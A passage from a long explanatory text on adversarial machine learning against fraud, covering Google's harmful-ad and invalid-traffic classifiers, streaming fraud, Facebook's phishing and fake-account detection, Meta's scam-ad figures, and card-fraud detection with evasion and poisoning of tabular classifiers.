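Advertisers could disguise themselves in many ways, so the classifiers used not only the words of an ad but also the layout of the page it led to, the links and redirects on the way, the images, and the history of the advertiser's account. Some features matched words inexactly to deal with deliberate misspellings. Because an advertiser could change a page after a reviewer had seen it, Google saved all of an ad's features when an expert labelled it. Otherwise the label "phishing" might end up attached to the features of a harmless page that had replaced the original.

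### Training on rare violations

Google needed to know which policy an ad broke, so a single classifier for "harmful" wasn't enough. A common approach is to train one model per category to separate that category from everything else. But the harmful categories overlapped. A page that offers fake designer handbags and steals card numbers is both counterfeit and phishing. If it were labeled only "phishing", the counterfeit model would learn from it that fake handbags are sometimes acceptable. Sculley and colleagues instead trained each model to separate one kind of violation from good ads, leaving out the other violations. Several models could then flag the same ad.

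Each harmful category was a tiny minority, and this class imbalance also affected the training. Google's basic method was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features to give each ad a score and penalises scores that are on the wrong side or too close to the boundary:

loss for one ad = max(0, 1 − label × score)

The label is +1 for a harmful ad and −1 for a good one. Training looks for weights that make the total loss small, with a penalty for large weights. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 ads are harmful, and a model gives every ad a score of −1. The loss is 0 for each good ad and 2 for each harmful one, which makes 200 in total, or 0.0002 per ad. The average loss is very low even though the model can't tell harmful ads from good ones.

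Sculley and colleagues got better results by training on pairs, each with one harmful ad and one good one:

loss for one pair = max(0, 1 − (score of the harmful ad − score of the good ad))

The useless model gives both ads in every pair the same score, so its loss is now 1 for every pair. It can reduce that loss only by scoring harmful ads higher than good ones. If the harmful ad scores 0.4 and the good one 0.1, the loss is 0.7. If the harmful ad scores 2.0 instead, the loss is 0. The 100 harmful ads and 999,900 good ones make almost 100 million pairs, but the program can sample pairs at random instead of using them all.

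This ranking method raised recall, the share of harmful ads caught, by up to 15% at the strict threshold that Google used for automatic blocking. Most categories presumably gained less. The paper doesn't give the starting recall or make clear whether the 15% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the older method caught 60% of the harmful ads in some category, a relative gain of 15% would bring that to 69%, and a gain of 15 percentage points would bring it to 75%.

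### A coarse filter, then fine ones

Some categories were still too difficult to block automatically, so Google used two stages for them. A coarse model shared by all these categories first removed clearly good ads from consideration. It had to pass nearly every harmful ad on to the second stage, where a separate, more precise model for each category checked the remaining ads.

For example, suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 ads are harmful, and the coarse model keeps 99% of those but only 5% of the good ads. The second stage then receives 990 harmful ads and 49,950 good ones. The harmful share rises from 0.1% to 1.9%, so the precise models face a less extreme imbalance and can concentrate on good ads that resemble harmful ones. The precise models cannot catch the other 10 harmful ads, because the coarse model has already removed them. More stages might have worked better, but somebody would have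 had to tune and maintain them.

Sculley and colleagues graphed the results for three categories. When blocking required very high certainty, two stages caught clearly more harmful ads than a single model. At lower certainty, the single model was sometimes better, and Google could use it there to choose ads for human review.

Google rescaled both axes of the graphs to hide sensitive data, so outsiders cannot tell from them how good either version was. A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 on such a scale might be a rise from 20% to 60%, or, if the scale runs from 90% to 95%, a rise from 91% to 93%. The graphs still show which method did better, but not by how much or how many harmful ads people still saw, which are the numbers that would matter most to a user. The secrecy is understandable, since the true figures could help advertisers judge their chances of getting a harmful ad through. NYNEX's researchers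 had met this kind of secrecy when they wanted to compare DC-1 with commercial systems.

### What the human experts did

Google's expert reviewers were expensive, but the company had tried cheap crowdsourced labels and found their quality too low, since recognising a violation often required knowledge of intricate policies. It needed the experts to judge hard cases, supply training data, notice new tricks and measure the system's errors. These jobs require them to review different ads. For example, an ad that is useful for training a model may be one that hardly anybody sees.

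So the system sorted ads into groups by how likely they were to be harmful, and Google decided how many to review from each group. Within a group, it gave every ad a priority:

priority = number of times people saw the ad / a random number between 0 and 1

Experts reviewed the ads with the highest priorities, calculated by dividing each ad's views by a randomly drawn number. An ad with 1,000,000 views that draws 0.5 has a priority of 2,000,000, while one with 1,000 views that draws 0.01 has a priority of 100,000. Popular ads are nearly always selected, which is sensible because they can do the most harm, but a small advertiser can never be certain of escaping review. The method also let Google correct for the uneven selection when it estimated how many harmful ads were getting through. According to Sculley and colleagues, it increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and cut the time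 needed for unbiased estimates to about a tenth.

The experts could also write rules, which were more precise than the engineers had expected. Rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, but experts could use them to respond to a new attack within minutes of its discovery. Google automatically removed rules that had stopped working. Learned models could also be updated faster than DC-1, which was rebuilt overnight. Training took minutes, and a few dozen labelled examples were often enough for a new category. Before a retrained model went into use, it had to pass tests on data it had not seen.

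Google relied mostly on machine learning for these problems, while Microsoft relied mostly on rules for similar ones. The most likely reason is that Google's examples were easier to label. An expert can open the page behind an ad and usually decide whether it sells fake handbags. Nobody can check a click this way, so Microsoft had much less labeled data to train a model on.

Sculley and colleagues also knew the academic work on learning against opponents. They thought Dalvi and colleagues' approach, which predicts what the attacker will do, was problematic in practice because real adversaries are hard to model accurately. They took Lowd and Meek's warning about test messages more seriously, and hoped that human review would make such probing less effective, because an advertiser can't easily work out a classifier's weights if a person sometimes makes the decision. They didn't test this, and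 the paper doesn't report how well the system coped when advertisers changed their methods. Google wanted protection from people who adapt, but it sought that protection through staff, monitoring and fast updates, and used the new theory mainly to describe the danger.

### Google's figures for harmful ads since 2023

Google now uses its Gemini language models for much of this work. Its *2025 Ads Safety Report* gives totals for the year, and PPC Land compares them with those from earlier years.

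| Year | Ads blocked or removed | Advertiser accounts suspended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 5.5 billion | 12.7 million |
| 2024 | 5.1 billion | 39.2 million |
| 2025 | 8.3 billion | 24.9 million |

The two columns don't rise and fall together, and neither measures how well the system works. Google may have blocked more ads in 2025 because it got better at finding them, because scammers used language models to produce more of them, or because it changed its policies, which it did 35 times that year. Google linked only 602 million of the ads, about 7%, and 4 million of the suspended accounts to scams. The rest included ads that broke rules on trademarks, gambling and the use of personal information.

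Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* states that the company caught over 99% of ads that broke its policies before they ran. The report itself is more careful, giving the 99% as a share of the 8.3 billion ads that Google blocked or removed. The figure therefore measures how early Google catches the harmful ads it identifies, and leaves out those it never identified. Up to 83 million of the 8.3 billion ads may have run before Google removed them.

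Google also contrasts Gemini with "earlier keyword-based systems", which can't understand what an advertiser intends. The contrast is a little unfair, because the 2011 system already used page layouts, links and account histories. A language model is probably still better at detecting misleading promises than a system of weighted features. Google reported that the change had cut incorrect suspensions of advertisers by 80%, but didn't say how many there had been or how it determines that a suspension was incorrect. If it counts successful appeals, it would miss a small business that gave up and went elsewhere. Advertisers still complain of mistakes, and Search Engine Land's *Gemini helped Google block more than 99% of bad ads* mentions reports of legitimate ads being disapproved in bulk.

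### Invalid traffic in 2025 and 2026

Google says its defence against false clicks has grown to more than 200 filters. Some remove a click before the advertiser pays for it. Others take up to several weeks to recognise a pattern, after which Google may withhold the publisher's payment and credit the advertiser. People still examine the doubtful cases.

Google's language models can also browse websites and apps as a user would, take screenshots and look for deceptive ad placements, PPC Land reported. An app might put an ad where a player is about to tap, for example. Because the models behave like ordinary visitors, they are presumably also harder to fool with a harmless version of the page. Bjorke (2025), in *How we're using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*, credited the models with a 40% reduction in invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive ad placement between December 2023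 and October 2024. The figure comes from internal data and doesn't cover other sources of invalid traffic. Bjorke added that Google tries not to charge for invalid traffic even if the ad has appeared. Microsoft had also separated serving ads from billing for them to deal with bots.

Since November 2026, advertisers have been able to see how much money Google's filters have saved them and how much Google has credited back, according to Sharma (2026), in *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*. This partly addresses Tuzhilin's problem, because advertisers can see the totals but not the rule behind any particular click. Fraudsters therefore learn little, but advertisers still have to trust Google about the clicks it charged for. Sharma also reported that advertisers' exposure to invalid leads, such as forms submitted without any interest in the product,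 had fallen by an average of 30% so far in 2026, but Google gave no overall rate of invalid traffic.

Other companies give rates, which vary widely. Rijo (2026), in *Education brands bidding on rival names face 9.3% invalid clicks, Lunio finds*, reported that the estimated rate of invalid clicks for education advertisers rose from 4.08% at the end of 2025 to 5.42% in the second quarter of 2026. On a $5 million budget, spending on invalid clicks would rise from $204,000 to $271,000, before any credits. The rate was 9.3% for ads that a school or college showed to people who searched for a competitor's name. Competitors have a motive to click on those ads, although the figure alone doesn't show that they did.

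At the other end, *SA advertisers lose up to R12bn a year to ad fraud* (Mawson, 2026) cited global data suggesting that one in five ad impressions is fraudulent. It also cited a South African firm that commonly found between 20% and 60% of spending wasted in the campaigns it had analysed. The firm's co-founder said he couldn't claim these campaigns were representative, and advertisers who already suspect a problem are probably more likely to ask for such an analysis. Some of the gap also comes from counting different things, since it is easier to fake a view of an ad than a convincing click. But twenty years after Google's argument with the consultants, the main disagreement and the commercial interests on each side are much the same.

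### False streams of AI-generated music

Music streaming services attract a similar fraud because they pay according to plays. Someone uploads a track, has bots play it and collects the royalties. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others divide a pool of money according to each artist's share of all streams. The fraudster's royalties therefore come from other musicians. Suppose a service has $1 million to distribute for 100 million streams, and a singer with 1 million of them expects $10,000. If a fraudster adds 5 million false streams, the fraudster gets about $47,600 and the singer's payment falls to about $9,500.

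Music generators make streaming fraud easier to hide. Five million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but a fraudster with 50,000 songs can reach the same total with only 100 plays of each. Botnets that kept below 20 clicks a day also avoided suspicion by spreading out their activity.

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detail about the problem. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks attracted only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer excludes the false streams it detects from royalty payments.

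The 85% figure is for the worst month. Deezer (2026) said in January that the share varied from month to month, and an earlier report by Michigan Public (2025) had put it at about 70%. Deezer also pushes the percentage up by removing AI-generated tracks from its recommendations, because fewer real people then come across them, while bots programmed to play particular tracks are unaffected. As with clicks, the figure includes only the fraud that Deezer detected. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it now sells its detector of AI-generated music to others.

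In 2025, 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent. Even if AI-generated tracks had 3% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent all year, they would account for about 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of the fraud. At least two-thirds of the fraudulent streams that Deezer found were therefore of other music. A detector of AI-generated music can help find suspicious tracks, but to recognise false listeners, Deezer also has to study the pattern of plays, as Microsoft did with clicks.

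## Phishing and fake accounts at Facebook

Criminals can use fake accounts on a social network, but stolen accounts are more useful to them because the owner's friends trust them. By the late 2000s, phishers were stealing Facebook accounts by sending people links to fake login pages. They then used each account to send the same message to hundreds of the owner's friends. People had learned to be wary of links in email, but they were more likely to click on one from a friend.

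*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, described the company's defence. The system checked every action on the site, whether reading or posting. It made 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second. When a user was waiting for the result, the check had to take less than 50 milliseconds.

Stein and colleagues called the problem adversarial learning, which they defined as a situation in which the attacker who creates a pattern does not want anyone to learn it. People who search the web, by contrast, benefit when the search engine ranks results better, so they have no reason to work against it.

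### The four phases of an attack

Stein and colleagues plotted one phishing campaign hour by hour. It began with a small set of accounts. Some recipients typed their passwords into the fake page, and the phisher used their accounts to reach more people, so the campaign soon grew exponentially. Facebook detected the campaign in hour 8, responded immediately and kept improving its response. As the company returned stolen accounts to their owners, the phisher had fewer to send from, and the number of messages fell.

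They divided attacks like this into four phases:

| Phase | What is happening | What Facebook wanted | How it tried to get it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Facebook has not noticed the attack | A shorter phase | User reports and automatic searches for unusual patterns |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed but is still preparing its response | A shorter phase | Tools for building and loading classifiers quickly |
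| Defence | The attack no longer works, but the attacker has not noticed | A longer phase | Hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is working on a new version | A longer phase | Features that are expensive to change |

In the plotted campaign, the attack phase lasted until hour 8. Suppose that the phisher sent 100 messages in the first hour and twice as many in each hour after that (invented numbers). The total would be 25,500 by the end of hour 8, and a delay of two more hours would raise it to 102,300, about four times as many.

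Facebook tried to lengthen the defence phase by hiding suspected phishers' messages from everyone except the sender. Microsoft kept serving ads to bots for the same reason. Facebook's method was probably easier to detect, because a phisher who also controlled a receiving account could check whether the message had arrived.

### When a worse classifier today is better

Stein and colleagues thought speed could matter more than accuracy. In their example, an attack has reached 1,000 users today and will have reached 100,000 by tomorrow. They would rather respond now with a false positive rate of 2% than wait a day to get it down to 1%. If those rates apply to the affected users, responding now produces 20 false positives, while waiting produces 1,000 despite the lower rate. Waiting also lets the attack reach another 99,000 users.

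This comparison does not always hold, because the number of legitimate items a classifier checks often depends little on the size of the attack. If Facebook ran a new classifier on 10 million legitimate messages a day, a 2% false-positive rate would block 200,000 of them and a 1% rate would block 100,000, however many people the phisher had reached. The case for speed is much stronger when the classifier only checks messages that already look suspicious.

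Facebook's analysts wrote rules, called policies, that decided where each classifier applied and what action followed. In one example, a message went to the spam folder only if it contained a link, one classifier gave a score above 0.41 for fake accounts, and another gave a score above 0.74 for bad links. Stein and colleagues noted that a classifier with poor accuracy overall could be excellent within the limits set by a policy.

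Facebook's engineers also had reason to hurry because the company faced many attacks at once. An engineer who spent another day refining the classifier for one attack wasn't working on the others. Meanwhile that attack was changing, which made the training data less relevant.

At first, adding a feature meant writing, reviewing and testing new code, then copying it to thousands of machines. The engineers therefore created a small programming language, FXL, that let them define a feature and load it while the system was running. One such feature was the worst spam score of any web domain in a message.

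Some useful features were still slow to update. Facebook could update the number of times people had posted a link within 10 to 15 milliseconds, but updating the number of different people who had posted it took up to a day. Stein and colleagues expected features that combined more data to be harder for attackers to adapt to. An engineer who wanted to lengthen the mutate phase might therefore have to accept a slower response.

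### Features that are expensive to change

Engineers ordinarily choose machine learning features for how much they improve accuracy. Facebook's engineers also considered how hard each feature would be for an attacker to change. Early phishing messages were easy to filter because their subject lines were predictable, but phishers could disguise the wording with little effort by inserting punctuation, formatting code or images. Facebook responded with features based on users' reports, signs of disguise and the IP addresses the messages came from. To change their addresses, the phishers had to use botnets or networks of proxies, which route traffic through other computers.

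Suppose a campaign earns $500, new wording costs $5, and access to enough new addresses costs $400 (these figures are also invented). If a filter relies on wording, the phisher still makes $495 after rewriting the message and will keep doing so. If it relies on addresses, the phisher makes $100 after one change and would lose money on a second. Dalvi and colleagues had also assigned a cost to each change a spammer makes, but they used it to predict the spammer's best disguise. Stein and colleagues, who cited that work and Lowd and Meek's only briefly, used cost as a practical guide for choosing features.

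Features that are hard for attackers to fake can become easier to fake over time. Facebook's early phishing classifiers relied heavily on IP addresses and the distance between successive logins, much like the velocity check for cloned phones. Once phishers had botnets and proxies, they could log in from wherever they liked. Malware on the victim's computer was even harder to detect because it used the victim's own IP address. One such program, Koobface, got past CAPTCHAs by showing them to the victim with a warning that the computer would shut down unless they were solved.

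The engineers found user reports most effective against malicious software. If an account sent many messages that a classifier rated as doubtful and many of the owner's friends marked them as spam, the owner's computer was probably infected. Facebook also learned from less deliberate signals, such as people deleting a post or rejecting a friend request.

Attackers could manipulate these reports too, so Facebook limited how often people could report and gave each reporter a reputation. Stein and colleagues did not explain how they calculated it. For example, if each report from a new account counted for 0.05 and each report from a reliable user counted for 0.9, 100 false reports from new accounts would add up to 5, less than the 9 from ten reliable users.

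Facebook had to treat fake and stolen accounts differently, deleting the fake ones and returning the stolen ones to their owners. Fake accounts had few trusted friends and no real history, so attackers were less careful with them than with stolen accounts. A fake account could still help an attacker get around limits on individual accounts or make a page look popular. A fake account becomes more valuable to an attacker the longer it lasts, so catching it early reduces how much it makes sense to spend on creating more.

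Stein and colleagues gave no error rates and did not compare their system with another. They wrote that they believed it had helped make Facebook "the safest place on the Internet", but a graph of one campaign is not much evidence for that. The paper is better evidence of demand for machine learning that withstands attackers, because Facebook had built a system around the problem of attackers who adapt, and its engineers described the problem in the same terms as the researchers.

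### Judging an account by its connections

Ten years later, Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, relied much more heavily on features that are hard for attackers to change. You can decide how many friend requests your own account sends, but not how many your friends send. Their system, DEC, therefore judges an account by its connections instead of its own properties. It uses more than 20,000 features of the people, groups, photos, devices and IP addresses connected to the account, and of whatever is connected to those.

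One feature might be the average age of a user's friends' accounts. Suppose a fake account has 50 friends, of which 40 are other fake accounts created one month ago and 10 are real people who joined 60 months ago. The average is (40 × 1 + 10 × 60) / 50 = 12.8 months. To raise it to 48 months, the attacker needs about 40 real friends instead of 10. Getting them means sending friend requests to many strangers, and rejected requests are also a warning sign.

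DEC uses at most 50 connected items for each feature, chosen at random if there are more. It then calculates averages, percentiles and other statistics automatically, so it can produce many features without anyone defining each one.

Xu and colleagues left out an account's own properties because a classifier tends to rely on them too much. One experimental spam detector checked whether a user had posted a link, and it flagged almost everyone who had. A spammer who discovered this could put the link's text in a picture instead.

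With so many features, DEC needed more labelled examples than Facebook's reviewers could provide, so Xu and colleagues trained it in two stages. First, they trained a neural network on more than 30 million accounts that users had reported or simpler systems had flagged, along with a larger number of presumably honest ones. These labels were easy to collect but imperfect, and reviewers who checked a sample found that 90% to 95% were correct. The network condensed the 20,000 features into 32 numbers. They then trained a set of decision trees on those numbers for 240,000 accounts that reviewers had labelled.

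The test used accounts that had already passed several of Facebook's checks, so the abusive ones were unusually hard to recognise. Xu and colleagues compared the detectors at 95% precision, where 95% of flagged accounts were abusive. DEC caught 22% of the abusive accounts with one stage of training and 50% with two. A detector that used only an account's own behaviour never reached 95% precision.

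Half the test accounts were abusive, so these figures would not apply directly to the live site. A detector that catches 50% of abusive accounts at 95% precision in such a test wrongly flags about 2.6% of the honest ones. If 5% of accounts are abusive, as on Facebook, the same detector would flag about one honest account for every abusive one. Facebook presumably used a stricter threshold in practice, which would catch fewer abusive accounts.

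### Did attackers adapt to DEC?

The live results are consistent with a stricter threshold. Over one month, reviewers labelled 20,000 randomly chosen accounts a day, and an average of 3.8% were abusive. Adding the accounts that only DEC had caught raised the figure to 5.2%. If those accounts would otherwise have stayed, and the attackers didn't replace them, DEC removed about 27% of the abusive accounts that Facebook's other systems missed.

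DEC's precision never fell below 97% during the month, and the share of abusive accounts it caught did not noticeably decline. Xu and colleagues reported that attackers had adapted to earlier detectors within hours, but that Facebook had received no reports of attackers doing this to DEC since introducing it. They took this as a sign that features based on connections are harder to evade.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. One month is a short period, and DEC had already been running for more than two years, so attackers may have done most of their adapting before the month began. Facebook also retrained DEC regularly, which makes it hard to tell how much of its steady performance came from the features. Any attackers who got past DEC would have been among the remaining 3.8%, and Facebook might have had nothing to report about them.

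Xu and colleagues explained why a short trial can be even more misleading. Companies usually test a change on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone. If a new detector protects only 1% of users, an attacker loses little and has no reason to adapt, so the detector looks excellent. Once the company extends it to all users, the attacker adapts and the results get worse.

DEC used 0.7% of Facebook's computing power, less than the accounts it removed had been using. It also reduced the human work of reviewing abusive accounts by 15% to 20%. But its decisions were hard to explain, and Microsoft preferred readable rules against click fraud partly because they avoided this problem.

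An attacker could also make DEC flag an honest person by surrounding them with abusive friends. Xu and colleagues thought this would be difficult, because the victim would have to accept several of the attacker's friend requests and could ask for a human review afterwards. In practice, DEC was weaker on accounts that did very little, since they had few connections to examine. Xu and colleagues weren't very worried about these because an inactive account does little harm.

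### Half a million accounts kept in storage

That now looks too optimistic. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), from Facebook's parent company, describes about 575,000 accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that had done almost nothing. An ordinary classifier therefore had no behaviour to judge. Meta thinks somebody was storing the accounts until they looked old enough to be useful to scammers.

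Meta found the fake accounts partly from signs at registration and partly from their names. A program had apparently generated Hindi names without following the rules of the language, which Meta compared to calling somebody "SSSSS KKKKK". This worked well, but a name is about the easiest feature for an attacker to change, and any language model can generate a list of believable ones.

Another network, of more than 500,000 accounts and pages, used AI-generated pictures to attract people, then told them they had won a prize but had to pay a fee to collect it. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a few devices controlled many of them. Devices cost money, so this clue should stay useful longer than the names. Meta added that many people saw the pictures as ordinary junk and might never have reported them.

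Scammers have also adapted to Meta's detection of fake celebrity videos. User reports about the most often impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, but scammers began posing as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers. Viewers can't easily check whether an unknown doctor is real, so these scams may produce fewer reports. Meta acknowledges that disrupting attackers raises their costs but rarely ends a threat.

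### What Meta's totals leave out

Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. The quarterly number had been as high as 1.4 billion in late 2024 and as low as 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. The total for 2025 was 3.5 billion, according to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*.

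Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that these numbers leave out sign-up attempts that Meta blocked, but include harmless accounts such as a personal profile for a pet. The numbers vary a lot because attackers create accounts in bursts. As with Google's 99% for harmful ads, the 99.9% is a share of the accounts Meta found.

The share of active accounts that are fake is more informative. In a report for the European Union, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. The share grew even though Meta increased its removals of fake accounts from 692 million to 1.1 billion between those quarters. The 5% is also no better than DEC's 3.8% several years earlier, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

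Meta removed over 159 million scam ads and 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It removed 92% of the ads before anybody reported them, and the remaining nearly 13 million only after a report. Meta now also publishes the precision of its enforcement across all its content rules. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at about 91% on Facebook, which means that roughly one in eleven enforcement actions there was a mistake.

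### Internal documents on scam advertising

Internal Meta documents obtained by Reuters give a much less favourable account. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the prize-winning articles. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. That figure counts every time an ad appears, so it can't be compared directly with the 159 million ads Meta removed.

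Meta banned advertisers only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance that they were committing fraud. By Dalvi and colleagues' reasoning about spam, this threshold makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one (0.95 / 0.05 = 19). Among 100 advertisers who each had a 90% chance of being scammers, about 90 would be scammers, and Meta would ban none.

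Instead, Meta charged suspicious advertisers more. This follows Stein and colleagues' principle of making attacks unprofitable, but here the attacker pays Meta, the defender. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that tests of the higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted advertisers was also told not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million in half a year. The limit counted revenue lost from scam ads as well as from honest ads blocked by mistake, so it would have constrained the team even with a more accurate classifier. Stone said the 0.15% was not a hard limit. He also called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads, but he didn't provide a better one.

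Meta's advertising business in China provides the clearest evidence that detection wasn't the only obstacle. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut the share of Chinese revenue that came from scams and other banned ads by more than half, from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and relaxed some restrictions, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere.

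In 2011 Stein and colleagues named user feedback and a view of the whole network as Facebook's two advantages over attackers. By 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of scammers messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. Stone said in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The drop may reflect fewer scams, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do.

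Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, more of it on Facebook than on any other platform, according to US government figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. The Commission said Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that post such ads in bulk and had not given users adequate tools to report them. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still respond before the Commission decides.

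If the Commission confirms its finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $9.6 billion based on 2024 revenue of about $160 billion. In the documents that Reuters saw, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion and was earning about $7 billion a year from the riskiest scam ads.

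## Payment card fraud

Undetected card fraud brings shops and banks only losses, whereas Meta earned money from the scam ads it let through. In Britain, card fraud losses rose from £122 million in 1997 to £373.7 million in the year to August 2001, Bolton and Hand reported in *Statistical Fraud Detection* (2002). Shops generally bore the loss, even when the card issuer had approved the payment. Issuers still had a reason to fight fraud, because customers who stop trusting a card use it less.

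Bolton and Hand expected criminals to change their strategy whenever they learned which detection method a company was using. But new criminals keep arriving, and many know nothing about past methods, so a company needs its old detectors as well as its new ones.

### How a company scores a payment

When somebody pays by card, a detector has a fraction of a second to approve or block the payment. It uses features of the payment, such as the amount and the shop's country, and summaries of past payments, such as how much the cardholder usually spends. For example, a sudden purchase of jewellery, which is easy to resell, is suspicious on a card that its owner uses only for petrol. A classifier turns these features into a score, and rules written by people can block a payment whatever its score. Investigators then check a few of the most suspicious payments.

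If nobody checks a payment, the company has to wait for the cardholder to notice and report a problem, perhaps after the next statement arrives. Cards obtained with false personal information can take even longer to discover, because there may be no sign of trouble until the repayments are due. Because of these delays, a bank that retrains its classifier every night can still be weeks behind the fraudsters. The data also contains mistakes, since unreported fraud stays in it as legitimate and customers sometimes report honest payments as fraud.

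### When Amazon investigates an order

Online shops can have a person investigate an order before they send the goods. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, described a system at Amazon that combines the scores of several detectors into a probability of fraud, then decides whether to pass the order or investigate it. If the shop would lose the cost price of the goods to a fraudster, their rule is to investigate when the probability is above this threshold:

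(cost of investigating + cost of annoying an honest customer + profit on the order) / (value of the order + cost of annoying an honest customer)

Suppose an investigation costs $5, annoying an honest customer costs $20 and the profit margin is 10%. The threshold is 43% for a $50 order (30 / 70), 14% for a $500 order and 10.5% for a $5,000 order. It never falls below 10%, however expensive the order. Butler and colleagues rejected the simpler rule of multiplying an order's value by the probability of fraud, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator and delay honest customers.

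However, their rule has this floor only because it assumes that Amazon earns no profit on an honest order it investigates. If honest customers still get their goods after an investigation, the same costs give a threshold of 5.3% for the $500 order and about 0.6% for the $5,000 one, so Amazon might have to investigate most of its expensive orders. Butler and colleagues said they had simplified the real system, which may handle this differently.

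Fraudsters test the system for gaps, and their orders tend to gather just below the threshold. When FraudFox learns from new labelled orders, it therefore gives more weight to those near the threshold:

weight = β × e^(−α × distance from the threshold)

With α = 10 and β = 1 (invented values), an order at a distance of 0.02 gets a weight of 0.82 and one at a distance of 0.3 gets 0.05, so the nearer order counts about 16 times as much. FraudFox can also forget old orders faster, so it adapts sooner when fraud changes.

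Butler and colleagues reported a "visible" reduction in fraud losses at Amazon but didn't say how large it was. They also simulated a sudden change in which a nearly perfect detector and a nearly useless one swapped accuracy. FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it forgot old data. But the simulation tested only one abrupt change, and a real fraudster would keep responding to each update. Butler and colleagues compared FraudFox with Dalvi and colleagues' method only in a list of features, so we don't know which would have lost Amazon less money.

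### Why attacks on image classifiers transfer poorly

Card fraudsters have much less freedom than attackers trying to fool an image classifier, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023). Someone attacking an image classifier can usually change any pixel and try again as often as necessary. One of the paper's four authors worked at Worldline, a payment company.

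A fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment but not the card's history or the recent fraud rate at a shop's terminal. Many of the features a fraud detector uses summarise past payments, so the fraudster can only change them indirectly. Suppose a detector uses the average of a card's last ten payments, including the new one, and the previous nine add up to $360. A new payment of $140 makes the average ($360 + $140) / 10 = $50. An attack designed for images might calculate that the detector would approve the payment if the average were $30. That would require a payment of 10 × $30 − $360 = −$60, which is impossible. The fraudster usually doesn't know the $360 total either, so can't tell how a payment will change the average.

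The fraudster may also lose a card with each attempt. Even an approved payment doesn't prove that a trick works, since an investigator may look at it later and block the card. Meanwhile, the company may retrain its classifier, so what the fraudster learned from earlier cards goes out of date. Lunghi and colleagues pointed out that these obstacles depend on the fraudster's budget. Somebody with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once and learn quickly. They left open how many cards a fraudster would need to be a realistic threat.

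Fraudsters have an advantage over attackers who doctor pictures, which normally have to look innocent to people. Investigators see so few payments that a fraudster usually only has to fool the software.

In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three image attacks to tabular data. All three succeeded every time on a small public collection of German loan records. When the researchers tested whether the attacks would transfer to a real fraud detection system, it accepted only 13.6% of the disguised frauds. The two tests used different data, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much harder a real system is to fool. A 13.6% success rate could still be profitable. If each card cost $20 and each successful payment brought in $500, 100 attempts would cost $2,000 and bring in $6,800.

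The same constraints matter for defence. A company can train its classifier on disguised frauds, but if it creates them by altering the summaries directly, it may train on payments that nobody could make. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, from researchers at the fraud detection company Feedzai, instead alters the payment and recalculates the summaries from it. On real card data, this prevented a performance drop of about 30% under attack.

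### Can fraudsters poison the training data?

Lunghi and colleagues considered evasion a bigger threat to card payments than poisoning. Fraudsters generally can't access the training data, and payment companies handle so many payments that even a large gang would struggle to make enough to affect the classifier. If a company retrained on 10 million payments, fraudsters would have to make 100,000 of them to supply 1% of the data, the share that Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack used against SpamBayes. But Lunghi and colleagues added that frequent retraining can give recent payments a disproportionate influence, which would make poisoning easier.

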